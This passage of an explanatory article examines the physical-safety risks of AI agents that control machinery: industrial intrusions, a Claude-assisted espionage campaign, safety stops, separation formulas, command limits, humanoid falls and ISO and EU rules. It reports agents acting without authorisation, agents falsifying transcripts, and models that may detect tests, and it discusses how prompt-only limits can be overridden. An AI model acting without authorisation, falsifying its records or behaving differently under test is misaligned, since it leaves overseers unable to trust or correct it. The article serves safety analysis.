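Neither incident involved physical machinery, but the same delays would matter with machinery. If an agent had left a valve open on the tank in the earlier example, the tank would have overflowed 20 minutes later, and the person with the authority to close the valve might not have found out until the next month.

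### Intruders who reach industrial equipment

People have already caused physical effects by breaking into industrial systems. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway. Water ran out at about 500 litres a second for around four hours before anyone noticed, about 7 million litres in total. Nobody was hurt. Norwegian authorities blamed Russian hackers and did not mention AI in their public account.

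The dam's machinery moved slowly and was easy to stop. A person who noticed after ten minutes would have prevented more than 95% of the release. An AI agent that opened the same valve would also have gone unnoticed for four hours, even if it acted no faster than a human intruder.

AI has played some part in attacks on industrial companies. In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, suspected that a language model had written part of the program that destroyed data at the manufacturer. The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms and cut its communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. The heat and power plant kept supplying heat. If CERT Polska was right, people used the model to help write the program,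 not to control machines.

Anthropic reported a more autonomous campaign in November 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Their aim was espionage, and Anthropic reported no physical effects. After detecting the activity, the company spent about ten days working out its full extent.

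Access to a company's office computers also isn't enough to damage its plant. An intruder still has to reach the control equipment, understand the process and get past mechanical limits, such as a relief valve that opens regardless of software commands. AI could make the first two steps easier for less skilled attackers, but neither the Polish nor the Anthropic case shows that it has yet helped them enough to cause serious physical damage.

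### Has an agent caused serious physical damage by itself?

None of these incidents is a verified case of a language-model agent causing serious physical damage without being asked to, and no such case seems to be widely known. The cars and missiles killed and injured people, but they ran specialised software unrelated to language models. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents acted without authorisation, but their actions affected only data. The closest examples come from the tests described earlier, in which Astra's commands damaged robot arms, a drone flew into a wall and a robot dog dragged a bin. Researchers were watching each time, and nobody was hurt.

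This is weak evidence that agents are safe around machinery, partly because they have had few chances to do harm. A simple calculation shows how little a short clean record can establish. If an agent has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident on any day, and the days are independent, the probability of no accidents in *n* days is

$$(1-p)^n$$

After 1,000 days without a serious accident, an agent's daily chance of causing one could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in 1,000 days. At the same rate, 1,000 agents working at once would cause three serious accidents a day on average. Nobody publishes the number of days that agents have spent controlling machines, so we can't do the calculation with real figures.

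Companies may also not know what their agents have done. OpenAI, which keeps unusually detailed records, found the access to Medicare only when it went back through old ones. A factory owner who finds a burnt-out pump may see only that something sent it a wrong setting. If the agent used an employee's account, the log may name the employee. The records can be unreliable too. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

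Some people may know about an incident and not report it. A damaged pump on private property usually concerns only the owner, the supplier and perhaps an insurer, none of whom gains much from publicity. They may also disagree about whether the AI agent, its instructions or a worn part caused the damage, and settle without finding out.

Deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide, since police, hospitals and safety regulators usually get involved. The lack of known deaths is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of reports about broken equipment, although there could have been a case in which investigators never asked whether an AI agent was controlling the machine.

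## Protections that act without waiting for a person

Engineers have worked for decades with machines that act faster than people can react. They usually build a safe response into the machine, with people deciding beforehand what will trigger it, rather than trying to make people react faster. Those decisions can be wrong. Uber had switched off the emergency braking in its Volvo, and Cruise had programmed its car to pull over after a minor crash, which the car did while a woman was trapped underneath it.

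### Stops, gates and limits

| Protection | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | 0.2 s to over 20 s, plus braking | Anything the person notices too late |
| Protective stop | A sensor reading outside its limits | Milliseconds to about 0.1 s, plus braking | Dangers the sensor can't detect |
| Interlock | A gate or cover opening | As for a protective stop | Someone already inside when the gate closes |
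| Restricted zone | A person coming too close, or the robot leaving its area | As for a protective stop | Objects that the robot drops or throws out of the zone |
| Speed or force limit | The machine's own speed or force | Continuously | Harm from a slow, gentle movement |
| Command limit | The content or frequency of a command | Before anything moves | Harmful commands within the limits |

Interlocks and restricted zones usually trigger a protective stop automatically. Only the emergency stop has to be activated by a person, so engineers treat it as a backup for these protections.

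The simplest restricted zone is marked by a light curtain, a row of light beams around the robot's workspace. The robot stops as soon as someone crosses the beams. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the robot can restart by itself once the person has moved away if sensors track the person's position continuously. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot works at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows down when someone enters the yellow zone, and stops when someone enters the red zone.

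These protections normally run on separate safety hardware, not on the AI model, largely because they have to be far more reliable than the model. A common requirement for a robot's safety functions, known as performance level d, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that an AI-controlled robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. If only one mistake in 10,000 were dangerous, the robot would make a dangerous mistake about every 2,400 hours, roughly 400 times the rate allowed for the safety hardware.

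### How far a robot must stay from people

For a robot that must not touch anyone, engineers calculate a minimum distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot has to stop, or slow down enough to shorten the required distance, before anyone gets closer than

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person may keep walking towards the robot at speed *v<sub>h</sub>* for the whole time the robot takes to react (*T<sub>r</sub>*) and stop (*T<sub>s</sub>*). The robot moves at speed *v<sub>r</sub>* until it reacts, then travels its braking distance *S<sub>s</sub>*. The last three terms are margins. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and *Z<sub>d</sub>* and *Z<sub>r</sub>* allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. Engineers call this rule speed and separation monitoring, and unlike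 the basic stopping-distance formula, it accounts for the person's movement as well as the robot's.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) works through the rule for a UR10e, an arm designed to work near people. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the default in the standards when nobody measures the real speed. The arm moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 cm. Without the allowances for the sensor, the result is

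$$1.6 \times 0.104 + 5 \times 0.004 + 0.05 \approx 0.236\ \text{m}$$

A braking distance of 5 cm is too optimistic for an arm at full speed. An arm braking steadily from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 milliseconds would travel 25 cm. An arm moving at 1 m/s would stop within 5 cm, so the comparison below uses that speed, with the same braking figures and again without the sensor margins.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Person walks | Arm moves before braking | Arm brakes over | Distance needed |
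|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.004 s | 0.17 m | Under 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.22 m |
| Person expecting a signal, finger on the button | 0.23 s | 0.53 m | 0.23 m | 0.05 m | 0.81 m |
| Alert bystander | 2 s | 3.36 m | 2.00 m | 0.05 m | 5.41 m |

A laboratory that relied on the bystander would have to keep everyone more than 5 metres from the arm, about 25 times as far as with the automatic system. Most of the difference arises because people keep walking towards the arm while the bystander reacts.

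In practice, an automatic system needs more room than 22 cm. The 4 milliseconds cover only the arm's controller, and a camera system that took another 100 milliseconds to detect a person would add 26 cm. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds for its robot, so a walking person would cover 85 cm before it stopped. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 80 cm for a small UR3 arm, which moves at only 0.5 m/s but takes 0.4 seconds to stop. Someone who runs or trips towards the robot could cover the distance faster than the rule assumes.

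The rule is useful for AI-controlled robots because it doesn't depend on the model's plan. A safety system can stop the arm when a person comes too close, whether the model has misread an instruction, written bad code or chosen a sensible movement at the wrong moment.

### When the robot is allowed to touch people

A robot that hands someone a cup can't stay 80 cm away from them. For such tasks, engineers instead use power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set values. According to *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), this caps the robot's speed at a value that depends on its mass and shape and on tables of permitted force and pressure.

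In a simple model, the body part acts as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. If *F* is the greatest permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *μ* the combined effective mass of the robot and the person, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

With invented values of 200 N, 25,000 N/m and 10 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.4 m/s. The limit takes effect before the robot touches anyone, so nobody has to react to the collision. But the speed is safe only for the load and shape that the engineers assumed. A heavier load lowers the safe speed. If the robot picks up a knife, the same force acts on a much smaller area, and an otherwise harmless movement can cut someone. Engineers can allow for this when the robot does one job with one tool, but a general-purpose robot may pick up objects they didn't plan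 for.

### Limits on what an agent may command

Software can apply the same idea to an agent's commands by rejecting values above a maximum or commands sent too often. These limits are more reliable when they are enforced outside the model. If the instruction "never heat above 80 °C" is only in the prompt, the model can lose track of it or misinterpret it, and an attacker might use another prompt to override it. A driver that rejects any higher setting still enforces the limit in all three cases. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify using controls outside the model to minimise an agent's privileges as one of the main cybersecurity challenges of complying with European law.

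The driver is also the right place because a limit on the model's replies wouldn't slow a script that was already running.

A limit on each command isn't enough if the effects add up. Suppose a driver allows at most 1 ml of a reagent per command and ten commands a minute. The agent can still dispense 600 ml in an hour, so the driver also needs a limit on the total. If the bench can safely hold 50 ml, the agent would reach that total in five minutes, and the driver could then refuse further doses until a person had checked the bench. Frequency limits need an exception for commands that make the machine safer, because otherwise an agent that had reached its limit couldn't close a valve.

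Checking a robot policy is harder. A policy that runs at 50 Hz issues a new command every 20 milliseconds, so a check on single commands has to finish within that time. A speed limit can be checked that quickly, but asking a language model to judge whether each movement is wise would take far too long. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a physical AI safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argue that current AI monitoring methods must become much more efficient before they can work inside such fast control loops.

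Alt and colleagues add that a model is harder to roll back, rate-limit or switch off when it runs on robots spread across warehouses, hospitals and homes, because somebody may have to go to each robot. A permanent network connection would let the owner stop a whole fleet remotely, but would also give intruders a way in.

### A smooth movement with a harmful result

More seriously, most of these protections detect only motion and force. They would not stop a laboratory robot from gently pouring the wrong chemical into a flask, because the robot touches nobody, stays in its zone and keeps below every speed limit. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They argue that existing safety standards cover only harm that follows immediately from an impact, and that engineers need new methods for working out the later consequences of a robot's actions.

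Chemical plants also have other protections. A scanner can read a bottle's label and block a forbidden combination, a temperature sensor can start the cooling, and a relief valve can release pressure without any software. But someone has to anticipate the danger and install the right device. A temperature sensor also reacts only after the chemicals have begun to heat up, so it limits the damage instead of preventing the mistake.

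Another AI model could check whether an action makes sense. It would have to judge the whole scene, because the same instruction can be safe in one room and dangerous in another. Alt and colleagues report that models that recognise a risk in the abstract have still failed to act safely in a concrete situation. They also cite the IS-Bench benchmark, where making a model reason about safety before acting made it safer but substantially reduced its abilities. A company might therefore be tempted to turn the safety reasoning off.

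The difficulty grows with the number of jobs a machine can do. As Rachman and colleagues note, most robots in use are still industrial machines that repeat a single task, such as painting cars. Engineers can list what might go wrong in a paint booth, but they can't do the same for a humanoid that loads the dishwasher, carries hot soup and looks after the medicine cabinet. Owners could apply the strictest limit to every task, but that would make the robot slow at all of them.

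Alt and colleagues propose attacking AI-controlled robots to find their weaknesses. They want to do this on real machines because they expect capable models to recognise a simulation as a test. Their laboratory will do this work, so they have an interest in it, but their reasoning is sound. The attacks would expose failures before customers encountered them, though they couldn't show that the testers had found them all. For now, the most dependable protection against a wrong but gentle action is probably to keep the dangerous object out of the robot's reach, for example by locking one of two chemicals in a cabinet so that the robot can't mix them.

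### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Most protective stops are designed on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. An industrial arm has brakes that clamp shut when the power fails, so cutting the power stops it in place. But a two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you". The makers say they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids, but most of these robots have only just begun to enter workplaces. Robots made by Agility work behind Plexiglas at a car-parts factory.

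By a rough calculation, a humanoid 1.7 m tall that toppled like a rigid pole after tilting by 5 degrees would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds. Its head would be moving at about 7 m/s, faster than the top speed of the UR10e arm. A bystander who needed 2 seconds to react couldn't get out of the way, so the safe distance would have to include the robot's full height.

Engineers can keep the motors running during a stop so that the robot can put its feet down, crouch or sit before the power goes off. This takes time and relies on the computers and joints that may have caused the problem. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that if a knee joint stops responding, its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance, then collapses onto itself if it can't. This reduces how far the robot reaches as it falls, but it would still land on anyone sitting at its feet.

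Other companies are working on when a robot should stop. According to Mint, Nvidia has announced a safety system that uses sensor data to halt a humanoid when conditions aren't safe, and Fort Robotics adds data from sensors mounted around the workspace. These systems might prevent unnecessary stops and the falls they cause, but they can't help a robot whose battery has just failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work includes control methods that cope with hardware faults and falls, but that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

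### Standards for robots

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first full revision since 2011. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the two editions. The new edition incorporates rules for people and robots working side by side, including the speed and separation rule, that had been in a separate technical specification since 2016. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and calls for manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The list of foreseeable misuses is much longer for a robot that accepts any instruction in plain English than for a welding robot.

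The new edition does not cover household products, applications with mobile platforms, or service robots that deal with the public. These categories include many of the machines that AI companies are most excited about.

Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots. ISO explained in its proposal for a new one that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, officially started in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The experts decided not to define "humanoid" because they couldn't agree on the number of arms and legs.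 They chose instead to cover any robot that may fall over without power, and hope to publish the standard around May 2028.

In June 2026, an ISO committee was reviewing a draft standard that covers humanoid robots. According to ISO's summary, it applies only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and it excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A humanoid could therefore meet the finished standard and still spill acid on someone. A revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was awaiting final approval that month.

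Standards aren't laws, but Franklin points out that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification.

### European law on machines and human oversight

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the directive that now governs machines sold in the EU. Its safety requirements cover software and autonomous systems as well as moving parts. Machines whose behaviour can change as they learn must not act outside a defined task and movement space. This rule is essentially the engineers' approach made law, and it suits a robot arm in a cage. The "defined task" is less clear for a robot that takes whatever instruction its owner types in.

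Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, will not apply directly to most such machines. From the start, the Act exempted some products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft, from most of its high-risk duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, added machinery to that group. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

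| Rule | What it covers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | In draft, expected in 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | AI with a safety role in machines | Due by 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, stand-alone systems | Uses such as recruitment and border control | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
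| Article 14, AI built into products | Products such as lifts and medical devices, but not machinery | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

Both dates for Article 14 are postponements. The original date for most of these duties was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Critics say the change leaves a gap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would show why. The AI Act's duties on data, testing and oversight won't apply to such a system until the Commission acts. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with risks at work, is less critical of the change. It notes that the general health and safety requirements for machines remain in force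 and that lawmakers meant to move the AI duties, not abolish them, but agrees that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

The gap probably matters less for emergency stops than for other oversight measures, because European machinery law already requires emergency stops on most machines. The AI Act would have added, among other things, measures to make supervisors aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Commission could extend this duty to machines by 2028. It could also require manufacturers to show how much time a supervisor has to intervene, which Article 14 of the Act does not require.
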